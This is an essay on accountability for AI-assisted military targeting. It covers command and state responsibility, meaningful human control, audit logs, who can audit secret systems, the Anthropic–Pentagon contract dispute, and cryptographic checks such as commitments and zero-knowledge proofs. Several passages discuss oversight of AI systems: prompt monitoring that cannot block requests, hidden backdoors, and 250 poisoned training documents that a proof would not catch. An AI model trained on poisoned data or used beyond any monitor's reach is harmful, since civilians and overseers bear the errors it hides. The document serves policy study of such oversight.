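1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The commander then knows almost for certain that an error will occur. But so does anyone who orders a long artillery campaign, and the law does not usually treat that knowledge as intent to attack civilians. The prosecutor would have a better case with a record of what the commander knew about this minibus, or about minibuses in general.

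### Command responsibility and "should have known"

Officers often use "command responsibility" to mean that a commander answers for everything a unit does. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, applies the phrase to commanders who have 90 seconds to judge AI recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". It argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet explain what standard such a commander must meet.

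Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective control. The commander must have known of the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, warn against relying too much on a "should have known" test for automated systems, although it seems to suit them because a commander can read about a system's faults in advance. In *Blaškić*, appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected such a test under that court's statute. They required information that had actually put the commander on notice, and wrote that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". Article 28 is deliberately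 broader, so a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court could still argue that a commander should have known, but could not cite *Blaškić* as authority for it.

Command responsibility also depends on a crime by someone else. A machine has no criminal intent, so it can't commit the crime that its commander failed to prevent. Crootof adds that a commander can't punish a machine and may be unable to stop one that reacts faster than a person. If the operator in the unlogged strike committed no crime, the commander can't be guilty through the operator under Article 28, and the prosecutor would have to charge the commander directly.

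Article 28 is more useful against the commander's superiors. If the commander's recklessness was itself a crime, a general who should have known about it and did nothing could be liable. Malik and colleagues point out that a superior may authorise a system long before it acts and later deny knowing what it would do. Dated records of earlier errors, and of who received those records, would make this harder to deny. *The Cove* proposes that after each AI-derived strike, units record the model, its confidence score, the checks made and any doubts about its training data, then pass these records up for review. The reports are meant to improve doctrine, but they would also give senior officers notice of problems.

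### State responsibility and war torts

A state's responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty individual. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own. Armed forces are such organs, so Malik and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter whether a soldier or a machine carried out the attack. They reject the more familiar test of "effective control" over a particular operation because that test concerns groups outside the state. Soldiers are still part of the state when they act on the output of software made by an outside company.

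The state is responsible only if the conduct also breaks a rule. The unlogged strike did, because the state's forces failed to verify the target. In the logged strike they may have done everything feasible, and the families of the nine dead might then have no claim. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) describes this as a gap built into the law of war, since nobody is liable for unintended civilian harm that is lawful.

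Crootof's 2016 article "War Torts" uses that term for serious violations of the law of war and proposes that states be liable for them even if no individual committed a crime. A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can seek compensation. Criminal law is meant to stop an activity altogether, whereas tort law can regulate activities that are useful but dangerous. Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, whose accidents forced courts to develop modern tort law.

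The article argues for strict liability, under which the state would have to pay without anyone proving fault. Investigators wouldn't need to reconstruct what each person knew, but they would still need to show whose weapon caused the harm and, under the 2016 proposal, that the attack was a serious violation. States would also have less to gain from hiding logs. If the logged strike was lawful, the families would be compensated only if the rule covered lawful harm as well as violations.

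Compensation can't replace punishment entirely, because a rich state might treat it as a running cost. States have also shown little interest in similar schemes. According to a study that Crootof cites, they negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental damage, but few entered into force.

### Tracing a decision to someone who understands it

Law usually assigns responsibility after the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what has to be in place beforehand. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use who

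- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects because of their role.

The idea of tracing responsibility back to earlier choices comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person would be responsible instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to groups. A pilot should check that the aircraft will let them do their duty, but has to rely on engineers and inspectors, so an engineer or inspector may be responsible for an accident.

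A technical trace links an outcome to earlier events, software versions and names. The tracing condition requires that someone involved had the right understanding, and a perfect log can lead to people who didn't. In the lorry case, the log identifies the technician who widened the language model's search and the supervisor who approved the change. If neither they nor anyone else realised that the model might now count one image as two reports, the tracing condition may fail even though the technical trace is complete. The condition could also be satisfied without any log, if an officer understood the system well and accepted responsibility for its effects.

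The tracing condition requires at least one person to both understand the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the limits but think the weapon's use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap. A document that lists the limits would not be enough if no commander understood it. Training commanders and testing their knowledge could close the gap before the weapon is used, which fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that tracing should help people prevent harm as well as assign blame.

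The wording leaves some room for abuse. "In a position to understand" could describe an officer who received a 300-page manual the night before. The condition also doesn't expressly require the person who understands the system to have the authority to stop it. An engineer might know its limits and expect to be blamed, yet have no say in where the army uses it. To apply the condition seriously, a force would have to name a person with both the knowledge and the authority, and record the appointment before deployment.

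### Whether a log blames the last person to click

More detailed logs could make blame less fair. Software records an analyst's name and the exact second of a click, but the decision to give that analyst too little time may have been made in a meeting that nobody minuted. An investigator working from the log will find the analyst first and may stop there. The researcher M. C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

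Crootof draws on Elish's account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. The plane had stalled so badly that its stall alarm fell silent. Whenever the pilot took the right steps to recover, the alarm came back on, which suggested that he was making things worse. Investigators who had only a record of his movements at the controls would think him merely incompetent, but if they also had a record of the alarm, they would consider the role of the people who designed it.

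In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, Khachatryan proposes recording a "responsibility matrix" in each system's logs and metadata. For every stage, from data collection and training to use and review, it would identify people or teams with the power to act. The log would then show the analyst's click alongside the names of those who supplied the data, set the alert threshold and decided how many targets each shift had to clear. If an order allowed 30 seconds per target, the log would show that an analyst who took 30 seconds was following that order.

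This only partly answers the worry, because senior people usually decide what the log must contain and who may read it. They have reason to leave out their own decisions, and an inquiry run by the same command may prefer to blame someone junior even when the log lists others. A matrix with forty names can also let each person claim that their share was too small to matter. For the log to work fairly, it must automatically record orders about pace, staffing and required checks, along with who gave them, and nobody in that chain of command should be able to remove those entries.

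Such records can also protect junior staff. The analyst who reportedly noted changes at the Minab site in 2019 could point to that note in any inquiry. But there may be no record of who decided, or assumed, that the tool holding the note did not need a link to the target database.

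## Who can carry out an audit when the system is secret

An auditor trying to find out why nobody had linked the target database to the tool that held the 2019 note about Minab would need access to both systems and to the people who ran them. The auditor would also need the expertise to understand the records, and enough independence that those people could not dismiss the auditor or rewrite the findings. Finally, the auditor would need the power to compel evidence, because people who fear blame may withhold it.

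None of the obvious candidates has all four. The table describes their position in the United States.

| Auditor | Access | Competence | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit itself | Full, to its own records | Knows the operation, often not the model | None | Can order its own staff to answer |
| Military lawyers and testers | Good, within their own programmes | High in their own fields | Partial, since they work for the same department | Little, since commanders can reject their advice |
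| Inspectors general | Broad, but the defence secretary can block some audits | Good on procedure, less certain on models | Fair, but the president can dismiss them | Can subpoena contractors, but only recommend changes |
| Congress's auditors (GAO) | Cleared staff, but agencies can delay | Good on cost and testing | High | Legal right to most records, but can only recommend changes |
| Courts | What the parties submit, minus state secrets | Depend on experts | High | Strong, once they accept a case |
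| Allies | What the builder agrees to share | Varies | Separate from the builder, but may depend on its supplies | Almost none |
| Vendors | Their own model, but often not its use | High for their own product | Low, since they have contracts to protect | None |
| Researchers and journalists | Public images, witnesses and leaks | High for images, low for software they can't open | High | None |

The auditors with the best access tend to be the least independent. The unit that struck the lorry could open every record but would be investigating itself. At Minab, journalists and human rights groups established what the building was and named most of the dead, but they could not open Maven's logs. An inspector general comes closest to having both access and independence, but American law lets the defence secretary stop the department's inspector general from auditing matters that involve sensitive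 operational plans or intelligence. An audit of targeting would almost always involve both. If the secretary blocks an audit, the inspector general must notify Congress.

It is harder to find one person with all the expertise an audit needs. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports that Gary Corn, a former military lawyer, told CNN that an investigation of Minab would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. A lawyer can say what "reasonable" means, but someone else may have to explain the model's test results.

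### Several permissions for one strike

Suppose an outside inspector wants to examine the lorry strike. The drone image is secret, so the inspector needs a security clearance and an official reason to see it. One company owns the vision model and treats its weights and training data as trade secrets. Another supplied the language model under a contract that lets the ministry receive the model's summaries but not inspect the model. The security clearance does not entitle the inspector to see either model.

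A ministry has the most influence over suppliers before it signs a contract. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) points out that the contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove. It argues that ministries need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, and lists opaque systems and commercial sensitivities among the obstacles. For the lorry model, the contract could require the company to keep every version in use, hand over its test results and give a cleared inspector access to its training data.

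A Senate bill would give the Pentagon more information about its largest AI suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. It mainly covers companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either have spent heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that has. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), these companies would have to report acute national security risks within 72 hours, and the defence secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. These reports could alert the Pentagon to a stolen or altered model. The reported terms concern the security of companies and models, so they would not help an auditor reconstruct a strike.

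Allies face further restrictions. NATO's operational command bought a version of Maven in 2025. Most NATO members have joined Additional Protocol I, which requires them to review new weapons and methods of warfare even when an American company built the software. An ally can measure the software's error rate on its own images, but it can inspect the training data only if the builder agrees. Intelligence-sharing agreements usually let the country that supplied an item decide who else may see it. If an ally's aircraft hit the lorry because of an American image, the ally's parliament might need Washington's permission to see that image.

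### American oversight of civilian harm

In August 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reviewed the plan in May 2026. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, two senior officials proposed cutting back the programme. Work stalled, although the defence secretary announced no decision. By the end of the 2025 fiscal year, the plan's deadline, the department had not fully met any of the objectives.

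The Army stopped funding a data platform for civilian-harm reports after finishing three of five preliminary versions. The platform would have stored reports from all commands in a standard form. The Intercept (2026) reported that, on the day the review came out, the commander of the war with Iran said the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept noted that the abandoned platform could have helped.

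The inspector general also had limited access and power. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, said it had checked the commands' progress against documents. The inspector general's team could not open the tracking tool to confirm this, and an official in the policy office said the tool's data were incomplete and inaccurate. Both of the review's recommendations were still unresolved when the review was published. One was to create a plan to ensure that the department obeys the federal law on civilian harm, but the policy office did not agree that a plan was needed.

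The Joint Staff asked for at least five of the review's conclusions to be removed but offered no new evidence, while the former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence told The Intercept that the review was a "whitewash". According to Just Security, the Pentagon inspector general's office began the evaluation at the end of 2024 and completed it during an upheaval that included the inspector general's sudden dismissal. The successor's earlier ties to the Trump administration raised doubts about the office's independence.

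According to a letter from House members released by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026), Central Command has one full-time staff member working on civilian harm, down from more than ten. The Center, which Congress created, reportedly has seven staff left out of more than thirty.

Members of Congress have also asked repeatedly about Minab. On 12 March, 121 House members sent questions. The Pentagon replied only that it had opened an investigation and would share the results when it was complete. In July, more than two dozen senators asked for the findings within a week, and a Pentagon official answered that the investigation was ongoing (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). House members wrote again on 8 October, after a strike reportedly killed five people at a wedding in Kuhestak. They asked, among other things, how many investigations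 of civilian casualties in Iran the department had started and finished, and requested answers by 26 October. The Minab findings were still unpublished in mid-November.

The senators and the leading House signatories were Democrats, who were in the minority. A letter from members has no legal force. A congressional committee can compel disclosure by subpoena, but it normally needs its majority's support to issue one, so the members who wanted to use that power could not normally do so on their own.

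Section 1057 of the defence authorisation act for 2018 requires an annual report on civilian casualties, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty has proposed that it include AI involvement. This would take little extra work if every strike record already named the software used. But the report can count only incidents that someone has investigated. The Pentagon's account of operations in 2025 followed more than a year of cuts to civilian-harm measures, according to The Intercept (2026). In July, Senator Warren and nine other lawmakers wrote that these cuts had left the department unable to comply with the law. With so few staff, the department might report no AI-related deaths only because nobody had checked for them.

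Some oversight continues. In May, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of how US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, conducts targeting. This is closer to an audit of decisions than the review of the civilian-harm plan was, but it concerns a different command from the one that struck Minab.

### Random audits after strikes

Investigations usually begin with a complaint or a news report, so they miss mistakes in places journalists can't reach. Steve Feldstein proposes reviews after military operations, which would be more informative if they included some strikes chosen at random.

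At the end of each month, the command would give an outside body a hash of its complete list of strikes and their records. A public lottery draw would then decide which strikes to audit. If the command knew the selection before submitting the hash, it could alter those records, and if it made the selection itself, it could leave out the embarrassing strikes.

Auditing 300 of the 13,000 targets that US forces reportedly struck in 38 days would take 12,000 hours at 40 hours per target, or about seven people working for a year. At $200,000 per person, that would cost $1.4 million, less than the roughly $2 million often given as the price of one Tomahawk missile. New satellite images and interviews would cost extra. The hours and salaries are assumptions, but even at five times the price, the audit would be cheap compared with the strikes.

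If the auditors found that 15 of the 300 strikes had hit the wrong thing, the true share would probably lie between 3% and 8%, or roughly 400 to 1,050 of the 13,000. The larger problem is that auditors often can't visit the site. If they couldn't tell what 100 of the 300 targets had been, the share of errors in the sample could be anywhere from 5% to 38%. They would have to publish the number of unresolved cases too, or a command could improve its record by making strikes hard to check.

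A random sample of strikes can miss the rare cases that matter most, so the auditors should also examine every strike close to a known school or hospital.

### What a vendor can know or restrict

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon produced an unusually detailed account of what a vendor can see once its model runs on classified networks. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on Claude but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

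The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the evidence about Anthropic's access as undisputed. The company can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The version for national security users gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and this monitoring can't block a request. The two restrictions exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical way to enforce them.

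A vendor in this position can't audit the use of its own model. After the Minab strike, Anthropic would have had no prompts to search for the school's entry, so it would have had to ask the Pentagon or the company that runs the platform. Asking can also be risky. An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in one operation in a remark to another Pentagon supplier, and a Pentagon memo cited this as a sign of hostility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

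A vendor has much more influence before delivery, because training determines which requests a model will refuse. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo, argued that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also feared that Anthropic could disable or change the model during an operation, and said the company had wanted officers to call for permission before making an exception to its restrictions. The America First Policy Institute argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor that can withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

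Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its two restrictions would not have ruled out Claude's reported role in Maven, where people make the formal decisions. "Any lawful use" also restricts targeting very little, because the law, as Lyngaas reports, holds commanders responsible but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the kill chain.

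Two courts have since ruled under different laws. On 27 August, the California court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the court saw no basis to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

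On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law also covers a supplier that might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks met this definition, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now treat any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions as a risk.

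*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Meanwhile, the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force.

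The court had already refused in April to suspend that exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court was wary of "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during a war. A court would probably be even more reluctant to examine how a command chose its targets.

A contract could let a cleared third party search the logs for a forbidden use and tell the vendor only whether it had found one. The search would happen after an operation, so it would not give the vendor the operational veto that Hegseth objected to. But a vendor that learned of a breach might refuse to supply the next model, so the Pentagon could still see the arrangement as a threat.

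### Checking records without publishing them

**Cleared auditors** are the simplest way to check secret records. They can read the drone image and the prompts, interview the analyst, and publish only a conclusion, such as that the commander never opened either report. Inspectors general and GAO already examine classified programmes routinely. The public has to trust that the auditors are honest and that the department showed them everything. Using two auditors from institutions with different interests would make it safer to trust their honesty, but both could still miss a log that nobody told them about.

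**Sealed logs** reduce the number of people who read the records. The unit encrypts each strike's record and splits the key into, say, five shares, any three of which can unlock the record. The command, the inspector general, GAO, a court and a congressional committee could each hold one. No holder could then open a record alone, and two who refused could not stop the other three. A similar scheme protects a backup of the key that secures the internet's address system. Recovering that backup requires five of seven people in different countries. There appears to be no public example of such a scheme being used for strike records.

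The rules must also specify when a sealed record must be opened. If the command decides which allegations are credible, it may reject them all. A better rule would open a record automatically when it is selected in the random draw or a listed organisation reports civilian deaths nearby. Sealing keeps a record confidential but does not prove that its contents are true or that nobody replaced them beforehand.

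Cryptographic commitments let an outside body detect later changes to a record. The body keeps a hash of the record, made with added random characters, and can later check the record against it. To commit to many records at once, software can hash them in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains. For 13,000 strikes, this takes 14 rounds, because 2¹⁴ (16,384) is the first power of two above 13,000. The command can then prove that one record belonged to the original set by revealing that record and 14 hashes, without showing the other 12,999 records.

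Web browsers rely on the same structure to check public logs that hold billions of website certificates, so scale is no obstacle. Like a hash chain, a commitment can't show that the original record was true or that the command entered every strike. The auditor still needs an independent count of strikes, such as one from the aircraft's weapon-release logs.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** go further, because they let someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A command could prove that the committed version of a language model produced a particular summary, while keeping the prompt and the weights secret. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced such proofs for models with 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes per answer on one machine. At 15 minutes each, proofs for the 1,000 recommendations that Maven can reportedly generate in an hour would need 250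 such machines running continuously. Proofs for only the 13,000 targets struck would need about four machines running for the full 38 days. Today's leading models are probably far larger, so their proofs would require more computation.

The proof would show that the summary came from that model, but not that the prompt was accurate or that the commander read the summary.

Proofs about training data are further from practical use. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) proved that a model had been trained on a committed data set without revealing the model or the data. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters, each training step took about 15 minutes to prove. At that rate, proving a training run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

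Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a check that takes less computation than repeating the whole training run in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer saves copies of the model during training. A verifier then repeats selected stretches and tests whether each copy fits the data it was just trained on unusually well, as it should if the developer reported that data accurately. They tested this on fairly small language models. The verifier has to see the data and the saved copies, so checking a military model would require a verifier with security clearance.

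Either method could show that the lorry model was trained on the data set named in its log, but not that the labels were correct. The proof would still be valid if the set already contained 250 poisoned documents when the developer committed to it.

### Whether an audit record helps the enemy

Some officers would object that any audit record helps the enemy. A leaked log could reveal what a sensor can see from a given height, or that a score below 0.80 raises no alert. The Pentagon gave a similar reason for restricting its old test reports. A central store of every strike would also be a target for spies. Even monthly totals could reveal how fast a force is using up its missiles.

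The secrecy objection applies mostly to publishing records and making extra copies of them. A targeting platform already has to hold the image, the score and the approval to work, so requiring it to keep them longer creates little new secret information. An outside body that holds only a hash of the records has nothing useful to leak. Encrypting each strike's records with a separate key would limit what a spy could learn from stealing one key. Some risk remains because cleared auditors can also be bribed or hacked, and each additional reader adds to it.

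Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Because the American database was secret, people outside the targeting staff could not notice that its old label for the building in Minab was wrong. The secrecy hid nothing about the building from Iran, which knew it was a school.

Some information also loses its military value faster than other information. The position of a mobile launcher may be useless to an enemy within a day, while a sensor's resolution can stay sensitive for years. After a mistaken strike on a fixed building, a ministry could usually disclose within a few months which label was wrong, how old the evidence was and how many people had reviewed it, and still keep the imagery and the alert threshold secret.
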